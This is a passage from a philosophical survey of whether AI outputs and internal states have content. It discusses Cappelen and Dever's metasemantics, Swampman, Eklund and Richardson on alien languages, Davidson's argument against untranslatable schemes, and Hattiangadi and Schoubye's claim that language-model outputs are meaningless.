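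They could reply that people can know things with borrowed concepts. Putnam could not tell elms from beeches, but he could know that a garden had an elm in it if a botanist told him. Perhaps an epidemiologist who reads the flag can likewise know that the patient is a case of trell. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that "trell" already has a definite reference for her to borrow. If the word gets its reference from the machine's state, and the state gets its content from what the epidemiologists can know, the explanation is circular.

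Another reply is to count future consumers. Epidemiologists may learn to recognise trell after studying enough cases, and we could apply the principle to the knowledge they will have then. But the meaning of the flag today would then depend on the training epidemiologists receive later. The reply also doesn't help if people could not learn the category with any amount of practice.

The shift also has a consequence for internal states. Nobody at the bank reads the value 13,483 in the middle of SmartCredit, so it has no human consumers. Only the units in the next layer use it, and it is even less plausible that a single unit knows something than that the whole system does. Either the value has no content, or it has whatever content would most help researchers who look inside the network. In the second case, its content could change if researchers with different concepts studied the network.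 That may be acceptable for an interpretation people adopt for convenience, but it is much less acceptable for an account of what the network itself represents.

### Swampman

Eklund argues that philosophers should generalise their theories even if AI is set aside, because Donald Davidson had already described a suitable case in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, the molecules there form an exact duplicate of a living person. This "Swampman" walks and talks as the person would have, but he has no ancestors and no past. Theories that require an evolutionary history for thought imply that he has no thoughts.

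Many philosophers find this hard to believe. Cappelen and Dever discuss Swampman and, on Eklund's reading, find the example persuasive. Eklund concludes that the example already showed the need for a more general theory. A theory of what determines meaning in general has to be right about possible cases too, so it does not matter that Swampman, unlike AI systems, doesn't exist.

Eklund thinks that Swampman is in one respect a better example than an AI system. Swampman is so similar to us that it is natural to think he has thoughts. A sceptic can say that people talk as if an AI system had contents only because this is convenient.

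Cappelen and Dever have a partial answer to the sceptic. On their view, the content of an output depends on what people can come to know from it, so the output has content partly because it is useful to people. They cannot accept every useful way of talking, since people cannot know something false. But their answer will not convince a sceptic who thinks the machine must have content independently of its users.

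The Swampman example is also less decisive than Eklund suggests. Davidson himself denied that Swampman meant anything by the sounds he made, and some defenders of teleosemantics accept that he has no thoughts. They can say he seems to have thoughts only because every creature like him that we have met did have a history.

Swampman and SmartCredit call for different generalisations, even if we accept that Swampman has thoughts. A theory can cover SmartCredit by letting training play the role that evolution plays for animals. That change would not cover Swampman, because nothing has selected any of his states for anything. A theory that included him would have to drop the requirement of a history, and with it Cappelen and Dever's account of how SmartCredit makes a claim about Lucie. Eklund is right that philosophers did not need AI to suspect that their theories were too narrow, but they cannot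 learn from Swampman which human details to replace, or with what.

The case of Swampman is even less help with unshared categories such as trell, because Swampman duplicates a person's brain. If he has concepts at all, they are presumably human ones, and an interpreter would begin with the ordinary meanings of his words.

### The contents that the book leaves out

Nikhil Mahant's review of the book in the *Philosophical Quarterly* shows how much the project depends on familiar outputs. Mahant takes the project's essential premise to be that the outputs of modern neural networks *seem* to have the same contents as the corresponding human sentences. Cappelen and Dever then try to explain how the outputs come to have the contents they seem to have. Mahant says their contribution includes several high-level observations about how such an account should proceed.

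The premise is reasonable for "Lucie is high risk". Someone who doubts the Kripkean account of that output can still check whether the content it assigns matches what bank clerks take the words to mean. Researchers cannot make this check for a feature they know only by its number, because it does not seem to have the content of any human sentence. If two generalised theories assigned it different contents, a philosopher could not choose between them by asking which sounded right.

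Cappelen and Dever could reply that one should test a theory on familiar cases and then extend it to unfamiliar ones, as scientists do when they calibrate an instrument on known samples. But two theories can agree about every familiar output and disagree about an unfamiliar one. A theory on which labels inherit their meaning from people and one on which training fixes it anew may give "high risk" the same meaning at a bank with careful assessors, but only the second applies to a category that no assessor ever had.

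In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever later admitted that the book had not considered contents that people cannot express. The book comes close to the subject in places, and its final chapter includes a story about neural networks that take over in ways people cannot understand. But its detailed account of content covers outputs such as "Lucie is high risk", which people can express.

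## The view that machines may need a different account of meaning altogether

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever tried to extend theories of human reference to cover SmartCredit. Their later paper, *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, considers machines that no such extension would cover. They claim that a system might express *alien content*, meaning content that people do not or cannot express. They also claim that it might have an *alien metasemantics*, meaning that its outputs get their content from a different kind of fact than human words do.

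Whether a machine's content is alien is a separate question from whether explaining that content requires a new theory. If a state of the data-mining system represents trell, as teleosemantics allows, its content is alien, but a familiar theory explains how it got that content. Conversely, a language model's sentence "snow is white" could mean just what the English sentence means, but for reasons unrelated to the habits and intentions of English speakers. Finding a category in a network that matches no human concept is therefore not, by itself, a reason to look for a new theory of what fixes content.

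### Contents that people lack

In the lifespan example, people at least know that they are looking for a predicate. In Cappelen and Dever's map-making example, they don't know even that. The system redesigns its own methods until nobody can recognise the results as maps, and even an ordinary map may contain nothing that works as a name or a predicate.

The strength of the example depends on the reason for calling the final product a map. Cappelen and Dever describe the system as searching for better ways to represent its surroundings, which assumes that its products still represent something. That assumption would be reasonable if a delivery robot used them to find its way, because one could then ask which streets the robot would have missed with a worse map. Without a use like this, a sheet of marks that nobody can read might represent nothing.

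Outputs that look familiar could also have alien contents. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, writes grammatical English, but its sentences, if they mean anything, might lack *truth conditions*, the conditions under which a sentence is true. Cappelen and Dever mention that the content of a sentence might instead be a constraint on probabilities. Some philosophers think that people who say "It will probably rain" aren't describing anything, but telling hearers to give rain a probability above one half. The content might also be a rule for updating a "scoreboard", a running record of what the parties to a conversation take for granted. Human sentences may already work in both ways. A machine's outputs would be stranger if they constrained probabilities in ways too complex for any English sentence, or updated a record of things that people never keep track of in conversation. Nobody has shown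 that GPT-3's outputs are like this. The argument is only that their English form does not rule it out.

### What might fix a machine's contents

The case for alien metasemantics starts from how meaning is fixed in human languages. Kripke's causal picture relies on the judgment that a name stands for the person at the start of the causal chain, whatever speakers believe about that person. Other arguments for externalism rely on people's readiness to accept correction from experts. Cappelen and Dever think this judgment and this readiness are contingent facts about human speakers. If a community ignored the history of a name and used it for whoever fitted their description, the causal picture would be false of their language. What fixes content could also vary within one language, with one mechanism for names and another for moral words. It could even vary between two speakers, if one person's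 "that" stands for what she intends and another's stands for whatever makes the conversation coherent.

Eklund agrees that a community could use "water" for anything that fits a description, so that their word would be true of XYZ. But he suggests that externalism might still be a necessary truth, because a creature may need the right relations to its surroundings to have any thoughts or meaningful words. If so, a machine's contents could depend on unfamiliar relations to its surroundings, but not on its internal arrangement alone.

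Existing theories give some reason to expect machines to differ from people. On a view that comes from Paul Grice, a speaker's intentions to communicate determine what her utterance means, so something else must determine what the output of a machine without intentions means. On a view like Davidson's, a speaker's words mean whatever makes the best sense of her as someone who perceives things and acts on them, and a machine may do neither. One could substitute the programmers' intentions for the machine's, or data input for perception, and Cappelen and Dever looked for substitutes of this kind in their book. In the later paper they allow that no substitute may be good enough. They refer to two of David Lewis's examples, a madman whose pain has none of the usual causes and effects and a Martian whose pain has the usual ones, but in a body quite unlike ours. Just as there may be no single account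 of what makes both states pain, there may be none of what gives people and machines their contents.

Cappelen and Dever again use GPT-3 as their example. Much of its training text came from Common Crawl, an organisation that archives web pages. They suggest that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" might depend, perhaps in a way that people cannot fully understand, on how Common Crawl extracts and stores text from websites. Alternatively, the conventions of English could give GPT-3's sentences their meaning, as they do for people's.

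They do not describe a mechanism by which archiving helps to fix meaning. The archive's methods affect what GPT-3 writes, just as a school library's stock affects what pupils write, but a shortage of books about snow does not change what the pupils mean by "snow". To show that archiving helps to fix meaning, one would need a case where changing the archive's methods changed what "snow is white" meant, and not just how often GPT-3 wrote it.

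Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a language model's outputs could have literal meanings only if the model had certain kinds of intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. They also reject the reply that deference to human speakers could take the place of these intentions. Cappelen and Dever could answer that the need for intentions is another contingent fact about people. But this answer works only if something other than intentions can give the outputs meaning, and not just anything can.

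### The pet rock

Cappelen and Dever illustrate the danger with an imaginary conversation. Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it is snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, takes part in no conventions and belongs to no causal chain of uses, so no theory of meaning gives it any content. Alex replies that those theories are for humans, and that a rock gets its content from the position of its quartz crystals. According to Alex, the cluster at the upper left makes this rock say that it is snowing.

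Alex has protected the claim from every objection by making up a metasemantics to suit it. Anyone who thinks that Common Crawl fixes GPT-3's meanings needs a better defence than this. Cappelen and Dever propose to ask first what content is, and then what could give rise to it. They compare content with a recession, which is a slowdown in economic growth. In a country with banks and wages, a recession may consist of high unemployment and stagnant pay. Among creatures who live by barter and have no banks or jobs, it could consist of a slowdown in bartering, but not of everyone needing a haircut.

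If content consists of truth conditions, the quartz fails the same test. A theory can extract truth conditions from the different ways people react to snow and sunshine. But the crystals stay where they are whatever the weather, so nothing about them could make the rock's message true in snow and false in sunshine. The test also applies to trell. Although the predicate is unfamiliar, the data-mining system's flags are true or false of familiar things, such as patients and birds, so one can ask whether a proposed metasemantics could give the flags truth conditions.

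The test does not work for contents that lack truth conditions, because nobody can say in advance what the metasemantics has to produce for them. Cappelen and Dever turn instead to meta-metasemantics, the theory of why certain facts and not others fix content. For example, one might ask why a causal chain fixes what "Aristotle" stands for, and not the descriptions speakers associate with the name. One possible answer explains this by the role that contents play. People use names to pass on information and build up knowledge about distant things whose properties they know imperfectly. If "Aristotle" stood for whoever best fitted people's beliefs, a few mistakes in the record could make it stand for someone else, and it would be much less useful for this purpose.

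### An AI that guides the economy

Cappelen and Dever apply this idea to an imaginary AI that helps to guide the global economy. Its outputs make no sense to people, who then learn that the content of an output is a probability distribution over sets of strategies for playing certain games, where a strategy is a full plan for how to play. The outputs are supposed to get these contents from the simulated games that the system plays, both internally and with other AI systems, and from how major stock market indices typically react to the outputs.

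Even if these facts connect each output with a distribution, it is not obvious why the distribution should count as the output's content. Cappelen and Dever answer that people attribute contents to one another to assess how they act and how they move from one state of mind to the next. For example, a woman who takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain acts sensibly, but she reasons badly if she believes it because of her horoscope. The economic AI does not act or change its beliefs as people do, but it has a job, so people can assess how well it guides the economy and how well it arranges its internal states to detect opportunities to do so. The distributions are the contents of its outputs if attributing them makes the best sense of the system as something to assess in these ways.

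People assess many things that have no content. A doctor can say that a heart is pumping badly without supposing that it represents anything. The distributions therefore have to add something to the assessment. Suppose an output gives a probability of 80 per cent to strategies on which depositors keep their money in the banks, and the depositors then withdraw it. Someone who knew the distribution could ask whether the system was wrong or just unlucky, and could check whether depositors keep their money in the banks in about 80 per cent of such cases, whereas someone who didn't know it could say only that a bank run followed the output. No comparable question arises about Alex's crystals.

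The example is easier than a real case would be, because people learn what the outputs mean from someone who already knows and explains them in English. "A probability distribution over sets of strategies" is an unusual meaning for an output, but anyone with a little game theory can understand it. The example therefore shows how people might come to accept a strange proposal as a theory of content, but not how anyone would arrive at the proposal, or what people could do if the contents had no description in human terms.

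The method also requires a machine to interact with the world somewhat as people do. Cappelen and Dever mention Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. They are more optimistic about lions, which resemble people in many relevant ways, and contrast them with the living ocean in Stanislaw Lem's novel *Solaris*, which does not obviously have anything like human goals. They regard AI systems as a mixed case. Unlike a lion, such a system plausibly lacks beliefs, desires and a body that it controls. But people built it to be useful to them, and it learns from data to draw distinctions that people also draw, such as between malignant and benign tumours. These similarities may be enough to give its contents a role that people can recognise.

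The same approach could matter for safety. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids robots from injuring humans, but a designer can build that exact rule only into a system that has the concept of injury. If all the system's concepts are alien, Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for one whose content depends on facts about human flourishing. One might also look for a concept that plays a role similar to the one the distinction between flourishing and not flourishing plays for people.

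If a machine has nothing like action or the weighing of evidence, Cappelen and Dever propose abstracting further: asking what role action and rational assessment play in human life, and looking for something in the machine that plays a similar role. They see no limit in principle to how many times this step might have to be repeated.

### Many levels or one general theory

Eklund objected that the levels in Cappelen and Dever's book would make meaning rest on an endless chain of dependence, and the same objection could also be raised against this proposal. He would replace the levels with a *general metasemantics*, a theory of what determines the meaning of any expression in any language, which fails if it is wrong about even one case. Theories of English, or of the economic AI's outputs, would be special cases of this theory.

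The answer to the pet rock still works after this change. The comparison with recessions did not need a ladder, because it starts with a general account of recessions and treats those among creatures who barter as a special case. A general metasemantics might likewise hold that a thing's contents are whatever makes the best sense of it as something that can be assessed in certain ways. People and the economic AI would satisfy this account in different ways, and the rock would not satisfy it at all.

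It is less clear what is left of alien metasemantics. If one theory covers both people and machines, then machines do not need a different account of meaning. They need the same account with different details, which is close to what Cappelen and Dever proposed in their book. In a note, they consider this possibility and are unsure whether the difference is much more than terminological. They observe that one could look for a single, very general account of what everything depends on, but that it might obscure interesting generalisations about particular areas. They also leave open whether a meta-metasemantic claim identifies something that the metasemantic facts depend on or just adds conditions that the original theory left out. If it only adds conditions, the endless chain need not arise.

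One disagreement remains, about a machine that has nothing like action, evidence or knowledge. Cappelen and Dever would look for a similarity at a higher level before concluding that the machine has no content. On Eklund's view there is no higher level, so the machine has no content if the correct general theory assigns it none.

### Languages that differ in structure

Eklund is more interested in alien content than in alien metasemantics, and he uses "alien" in a stricter sense. In *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, he gives the example of a language without nouns from a story by Jorge Luis Borges. It has a verb that means roughly "to moon", and its speakers say "upward behind the onstreaming it mooned" to report that the moon rose above the river. Eklund thinks even this language stays within known categories, because it relies on verbs.

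For Eklund, a language is alien only if it has expressions with a different kind of meaning. The sentences of an alien language might consist of parts from unfamiliar logical categories, none of which names a thing or ascribes a property to it. Or the language might have no sentences with truth conditions at all. Grue-like predicates do not make a language alien in this sense, even if they are too odd for people to learn. Trell is alien content for Cappelen and Dever, but for Eklund it would just be an unfamiliar predicate.

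Davidson apparently thought that every sentence must involve predication, since he wrote that anyone who does not understand predication does not understand how any sentence works. Eklund replies that Davidson had considered only familiar languages. But it is surprisingly hard to give a counterexample. Frank Ramsey observed that nothing rules out propositions made up entirely of expressions of one type. Peter Sullivan says we can make no sense of "Socrates Plato", and that expressions that did combine in this way would belong to a kind of thought altogether alien to us. Eklund thinks we can easily make sense of it. People could adopt a convention that two names side by side mean that their bearers are identical, so that the strange-looking "Socrates Plato" would express the ordinary thought that Socrates is Plato. By a similar convention, "mortal senile wise" could express the equally ordinary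 thought that something is mortal, senile and wise.

In a review of Eklund's 2024 book *Alien Structure*, Mahant (2025) describes a general version of this point, called the "disguise objection". On this objection, a language is not alien if people can paraphrase its sentences in a familiar one. Eklund rejects the objection but agrees that differences in grammar are not enough to make a language alien. According to Mahant, Eklund also argues that maps may express the same kind of propositions as English sentences, because the differences may lie only in the vehicle. For example, a map and a sentence can both represent a station as north of a river. This weakens the example of the map-making system, because strange projections and symbols are differences in the vehicle. The system's last map might still represent the station as north of the river, in a form that nobody can read.

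Languages without truth conditions raise other problems. Lewis thought that a semantics must deal with truth conditions. For him, the meaning of a sentence, combined with the facts about any possible world, determines whether the sentence is true there, so one can treat the meaning as the set of worlds in which the sentence is true. On his account, a population uses a language if its members have a convention of trying to utter only true sentences of it and of believing what others utter. Eklund asks why some other property, which he calls truth*, could not replace truth throughout this account. One candidate is provability. Some philosophers have identified truth with a kind of provability, but one could also distinguish the two and explain the meaning of a sentence by what would prove it.

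Eklund does not find every departure from truth conditions very strange. Expressivists, for instance, think that "murder is wrong" expresses an attitude to murder and does not describe it. A more alien language would describe the world, much as ordinary statements do, without having truth conditions. It is doubtful whether a language based on provability would qualify, because a critic could say that each of its sentences is true just when there is a proof of it, which would give the sentences truth conditions.

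### Two tests for an alien language

Eklund also discusses a language devised by the philosopher Agustín Rayo, which seems to do without subjects and predicates but keeps truth conditions. Its words all belong to one grammatical category, and strings of them correspond systematically to sets of possible worlds. Eklund compares the structure of these strings to that of coordinates. A toy version could arrange the possible worlds in a grid, so that "7 4" picks out the worlds in row 7 and column 4. If those are exactly the worlds in which it is snowing, "7 4" is true just when it is snowing, even though neither "7" nor "4" stands for snow or anything else.

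Any such invention must be a system of representations, and it must really be alien. Rayo's language could fail either test. Correlating things with sets of worlds is easy, and Alex could do it for every arrangement of quartz crystals without making the rock represent anything. And if the strings do represent something, speakers might understand "7 4" only by translating it into "it is snowing", which would make the language just a code for a familiar one.

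Eklund sets out several views of what makes something a representation and what makes it alien. A *superficialist* thinks there is nothing deep to discover here: strings are representations if they match sets of worlds, and they are alien if they look different enough from familiar sentences. Rayo's language easily meets both conditions. Alex's correlation of crystals with worlds seems to meet them too, although a superficialist can say that Alex has only defined a possible language, which the rock does not use.

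On a *metaphysics-first* view, one must first settle what *propositions* are, the things that sentences express. Suppose every simple proposition is a complex of one or more objects and a property or relation, such as Socrates and wisdom, a view that goes back to Bertrand Russell. Then there are no alien languages, because any sentence that expresses a proposition expresses something with this familiar structure. If propositions are instead sets of possible worlds, almost any system that matches them will do, and the view may agree with superficialism. So the answer follows almost directly from one's theory of propositions, and philosophers disagree about that too.

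On a *cognition-first* view, what matters is whether some possible thinker could use the system to represent things, and how. Rayo's language would be alien if a thinker could think in coordinates, but not if anyone who used it had to translate it into thoughts with subjects and predicates. Eklund imagines higher creatures whose language has a separate, unstructured sentence for every set of possible worlds. Humans could not speak it because our minds are too limited. But a defender of the cognition-first view might doubt that even these creatures could, since it is hard to see what would connect each sentence with one set of worlds and not another. One could try to introduce an unstructured sentence "S" by stipulating that it expresses the same set of worlds as "snow is white", but the defender might reply that "S" only looks unstructured.

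Eklund is not sure he finds the cognition-first view attractive, but it suggests a reason to think about AI in particular. Gabe Dupre, following Noam Chomsky, argues that people acquire language with the help of innate structures specific to it, whereas deep learning uses general methods to reproduce what people say. If this is right, a language model may produce familiar sentences through unfamiliar processing. Its "snow is white" would then be an ordinary-looking sentence with an alien structure, the reverse of "Socrates Plato".

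Eklund calls this speculation, and he allows that the most reasonable view may be that the model's sentences have their usual meaning, since a general learner can learn English with its actual structure. He gives more weight to the possibility of a language that an AI system develops itself, because there would be no reason to assume that it had the structure of human languages. Even this depends on Chomsky's claims about innate structures, which some researchers reject.

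### How much "why not?" shows

Eklund concedes that there may be objections like these to every example of an alien language. He still believes that such languages are possible, because he has considered and rejected particular arguments against them and sees nothing else that would rule them out. Mahant quotes a related thought from the book, that it would be a miracle if all possible languages were among the familiar ones.

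This is a fair argument about possibility in general. Human languages developed among creatures with particular bodies and needs, and it would be odd if they included every way of representing the world. But the lack of a refutation is strong evidence for a claim only if someone would probably have found one by now, and few philosophers have looked for arguments against alien languages in Eklund's sense. The thought about miracles is also weaker than it seems, because there could be countless unfamiliar languages with different vocabulary and grammar but the same kinds of meaning as ours.

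The argument also does not help us recognise an alien language. Mahant points out that if very odd strings can express ordinary propositions, the link between grammar and content must be loose. Beings who spoke perfect English might then be expressing alien propositions. To find out, we would need a way to connect their sentences with contents, and Mahant thinks this may require looking at the speakers' conventions and mental capacities.

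### Alien thinking instead of alien language

Richardson (2026) argues that mental capacities make a language alien. His paper, *How to Speak an Alien Language*, is a reply to Eklund's book in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*. It begins with Eklund's distinction between describing an alien feature of reality and presenting it. English can describe such features, if only by calling them alien, but Eklund thinks that only an alien language can present them. To present something is partly to represent it in a sentence that shares its structure. Even if the letter "A" meant that Socrates is wise, it would lack the structure that "Socrates is wise" uses to show that a thing has a property.

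Richardson argues that English could in principle present anything that an alien language can. If angels speak a language with the word "flurg", people can stipulate that their own word "F" refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund had objected that people would then refer to the same thing as the angels without representing it in the same way. Richardson thinks people could borrow the angels' way of representing it too. Even the letter "A" could display the structure of the fact that Socrates is wise, if people took its crossbar to stand for Socrates, the rest of the letter for wisdom, and the connection between them for his being wise. The structure a sign displays therefore depends on how people understand the sign, not on its shape. So people could also stipulate that "F" has the logical form of "flurg", or at least that it shares whatever aspects of that form matter for matching reality.

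The stipulation about "flurg" is less convincing than the one about "A". People can match the parts of the letter with the parts of the fact because they already know both structures. Richardson admits being unable to construct such a match for an alien word, since that would require describing the alien structure in familiar terms, and claims only that it is unclear what would make the stipulation impossible. Eklund's own argument has the same "why not?" form. Even if the stipulation succeeded, Eklund, who allows that people might be able to learn an alien language, could say that it added an alien category to English rather than showing that English could present alien things all along.

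Richardson's own definition of an alien language is useful even if this argument fails. It relies on a distinction between understanding an utterance *indirectly*, by knowing that it has a certain meaning, and understanding it *directly*, by entertaining or believing the thought it expresses when one hears it. People could understand the angels indirectly, because they could know that "flurg" refers to whatever the angels use it for, but they might be unable to have the thought that direct understanding requires. On Richardson's definition, a language is alien if understanding all of it directly requires mental resources that people do not use to understand familiar languages, or requires using familiar resources in a fundamentally different way.

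People may still be able to understand a language that is alien in this sense. Richardson describes a language that one can understand directly only by forming mental images. If ordinary languages do not require imagery, this language is alien, even though people can form images. Richardson acknowledges that one could dispute the example's assumption that a language can determine how its speakers have to think.

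The definition also helps to distinguish complicated categories from alien ones. Suppose the rule for a machine's category joined ten thousand ordinary conditions with "and". Nobody could keep the rule in mind, but Richardson would not call it alien, because people who understand "and" and each condition have the right kinds of mental resources and lack only the memory and time. An alien category would require a kind of thinking that no human language requires. A researcher might understand a machine's flag indirectly, by knowing that it stood for such a category, but be unable to think of the category directly. It is less clear whether the machine could do so. By mental resources Richardson means mental states, attitudes and processes, and someone who thinks that a network has none of these will conclude that nobody, including the machine, understands the category directly.

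## The view that what cannot be interpreted has no content

Someone who thinks that neither people nor the machine can understand an alien category may conclude that there is nothing to understand. Philosophers have reached this conclusion by two unrelated arguments. Davidson asked what could show that something was a language if nobody could translate it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack what a speaker needs in order to mean anything.

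### Languages that nobody could translate

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) argues against the idea that people could have radically different *conceptual schemes*, systems of categories for organising experience. He ties schemes to languages, so that two languages express the same scheme if people can translate one into the other. A radically different scheme would need a language we could not translate, and he argues that we can make no sense of such a language.

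Davidson mentions a quick argument for this view. Any evidence that we could not interpret some activity as language would also be evidence that the activity was not language. He thinks this is true but does not want to assume it, because that would simply make translatability the test for being a language. So he considers what other test there could be.

If a language is whatever organises the world, or our experience of it, then what it organises must have parts. A person can organise a closet by arranging the shoes in it, but would not know how to organise the closet while leaving its contents alone. To say that speakers organise experience, we have to say which items they organise, such as losing a button or hearing an oboe. We pick out these items by familiar principles, so their language would have to be very like ours.

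Or perhaps a language is whatever yields theories that fit the evidence. Davidson replies that a theory that fits all possible evidence is just a true theory. An alien scheme would then be one that was largely true but that we could not translate. To rule this out, he uses a condition that the logician Alfred Tarski placed on theories of truth. An English theory of truth for German must imply, for every German sentence, a statement like this:

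*"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.*

Tarski's condition requires a theory of truth for a language to entail, for each sentence of the language, a statement like "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white." The right-hand side translates the German sentence, so nobody can complete such a statement for a sentence that has no translation. Davidson thinks this condition captures our best intuition about truth. He concludes that we do not understand what it is for a sentence to be true independently of translation.

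This is probably the weakest step. Nobody in 1750 could have completed the statement for our sentence "Electrons have negative charge", because English had no word for electrons. That limit on what people could say then does not make our sentence meaningless. Davidson could answer that English later acquired the word. But then his argument requires only that some extension of our language could express whatever a machine expresses, and people might extend it by learning a word for the machine's category.

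The argument also denies content only to what cannot be translated, not to everything that nobody has translated yet. The tablets in Linear B, an ancient Greek script that Michael Ventris deciphered in 1952, had meaning even while nobody could read them. An unshared category could likewise have content before anyone can translate it, though on this view people have little reason to say that it does until then.

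### What the argument allows

Davidson directs this argument at whole languages. He accepts that one language may contain a simple predicate with no matching predicate in another language. We can make sense of such a gap if speakers of both languages recognise the same objects and most of the translation works. The lifespan example seems to involve such a gap. The data-mining system has no other sentences to translate, but people supplied its records and know that it is sorting patients, birds and weather. The argument therefore gives no strong reason to deny that the system's category, trell, has content. It gives a stronger reason to doubt that the map-making system's categories have content, because by the end of the redesign people can translate nothing.

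Even a small gap can be hard to establish, because interpreters have to work out what speakers believe and what they mean at the same time. If a friend sees a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl, he may have mistaken one kind of boat for another. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably uses "yawl" for ketches. Davidson thinks interpreters cannot begin without assuming that speakers are right about most things, a principle known as *charity*.

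When the data-mining system flags a high-pressure system, it might be misapplying the familiar concept of disease or correctly applying an unfamiliar one. Davidson sees no clear line between the two cases, and says that neither a general principle nor evidence can force us to attribute such a difference to beliefs instead of concepts. He infers that we could never be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts. But the principle of charity seems to support attributing the unfamiliar concept here. If the flags reliably predict early deaths, false beliefs about disease would be a poor explanation of the system's success.

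Davidson thinks that if we cannot make sense of conceptual schemes that differ, we cannot make sense of there being only one, so he does not conclude that everyone has the same concepts. On his view, therefore, the claim that a wholly uninterpretable machine has content is unintelligible, which is not quite the same as being false.

### Nagel's nine-year-olds

*Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward 2009) examines Thomas Nagel's objection, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), to this way of arguing. Nagel attributes to Davidson the thesis that we must be able to conceive of whatever exists, if not now then after learning more. He finds the thesis self-important, given how small a part of the universe we are.

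Nagel compares us with people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. We can grasp truths that they cannot. If they used Davidson's argument, they would wrongly conclude that our talk of higher mathematics expressed no truths, since they could never translate it. There could be beings as far above us as we are above these people, and we might be wrong in the same way if we applied the argument to them.

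This comparison is persuasive within limits. The nine-year-olds could translate a lot of what we say, for instance about food and the weather, and they would have good reason to think the rest was language too, because the same people said it in the same conversations. The comparison gives much less support to the claim that there is content in a machine when all of its outputs are incomprehensible.

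Edward complains that Nagel only explains why it is natural to reject Davidson's claim, and does not discuss the appeal to Tarski. He also thinks that Davidson can accept the existence of higher minds. Suppose a child who knows how to play chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players explain, demonstrating on the board, that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves. The child knows every word of the explanation but cannot follow it. A truth may therefore be expressible in someone's language and still be beyond their understanding. Edward argues that Davidson denies only that there are truths our language cannot express, and can accept that it can express some truths we could never understand.

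This defence covers a rule that joins ten thousand ordinary conditions, because someone could write the rule out in English even if nobody could keep it in mind. But no combination of human concepts, however long, matches an unshared category, so the defence does not extend to one.

### When interpretation fails

Cappelen and Dever offer two replies to a follower of Davidson. One is that interpreters might recognise an alien's activity as intelligent and see that it was classifying objects, yet find that none of their own categories grouped the objects the same way. Davidson already accepts that this could happen with a single category. If no categories matched, he would ask how the interpreters knew what the alien believed and wanted, since he doubts that we can attribute complex beliefs to speakers without translating their words. The interpreters might still be able to identify simple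 beliefs and desires without translation. A creature that keeps removing certain stones from a pile presumably wants to do something with them, even if nobody can say what the stones have in common.

The other reply, which Cappelen and Dever consider more important, is that the method might not apply to machines at all. Depending on the version, it requires a subject that has beliefs and desires, acts rationally or has knowledge. They suggest that current AI systems have nothing like desires and have states that resemble beliefs only by analogy. But a sceptic can accept this and say it is why such systems have no content. Answering the sceptic requires another account of where the content comes from. Teleosemantics is one candidate, because it requires a history of selection rather than desires. Cappelen and Dever suggest interpreting a machine through its relation to the desires of the people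 it serves.

Success in interpretation may also depend on the evidence interpreters use. *Radical interpretation* is the task of working out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Davidson's version, which in effect starts from facts about behaviour, with David Lewis's, which starts from all the physical facts, so interpreters can look inside. If the data-mining system only prints flags, many interpretations may fit its behaviour, and a record of its internal activity might exclude some of them. Failure to interpret the flags is therefore weak evidence that the system has no content.

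### Words without intentions

People have no trouble interpreting ChatGPT's sentences, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that these sentences are meaningless anyway. Their argument has two premises:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain communicative intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models do not have them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with examples of ambiguity. In one, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". It is actually a cricket bat. Her hearers can see that, so they take her to mean a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention helped to determine what she said, even though her hearers had good reason to interpret it differently.

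They then generalise. A written sentence is a string of marks that could have different meanings in infinitely many possible languages. The conventions of English give the marks a meaning, but something has to determine that the speaker is following those conventions and not others. For example, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. The speaker's intentions determine which conventions apply. These intentions can be implicit, so a child can have them without any concept of a convention. Sita has a separate concept for each kind of bat, and her intention is the fact that a thought containing one of those concepts explains her words.

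For the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye look at how language models work. A model first breaks text into *tokens*, common strings of characters that may not match words, and represents them by lists of numbers called *vectors*. They say that "bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to the animal or the cricket bat. The same kind of network can also learn from images, protein data or brain scans, and nothing in the vectors shows which they encode. Training only rewards the model for predicting tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about correlations between tokens. When someone asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train goes there and says so. A model asked the same question computes a probability for each possible next token and picks one, partly at random.

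The point about "bat" holds only for the vector the model starts with. Later layers combine it with information from surrounding words, so the activity for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that any set of vectors is still open to many interpretations, but so is brain activity, since nerve cells send similar electrical pulses whether a signal comes from the eye or the ear. If connections to the world settle what brain activity represents, we need a reason to think they could not do the same for a network.

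The first premise is also open to doubt. Sita's example shows that an intention can override the natural interpretation, but it does not show that only an intention can settle the meaning. A station's computer can announce that the next train leaves at 14:05 even if nobody intended to say so. One could answer that the programmers intended such announcements to give departure times, but then it is unclear why the intentions of people who train a chatbot to answer questions in English should not also count.

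### Borrowing a meaning without intending to

Externalists have a more developed reply. Mandelkern and Linzen, whom Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, describe a student who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact Gödel proved it, and the student knows nothing else about Peano. When she repeats the claim, she still says something false about Peano, because she learned the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models can acquire names in this way too, since their training text has a history of meaningful use.

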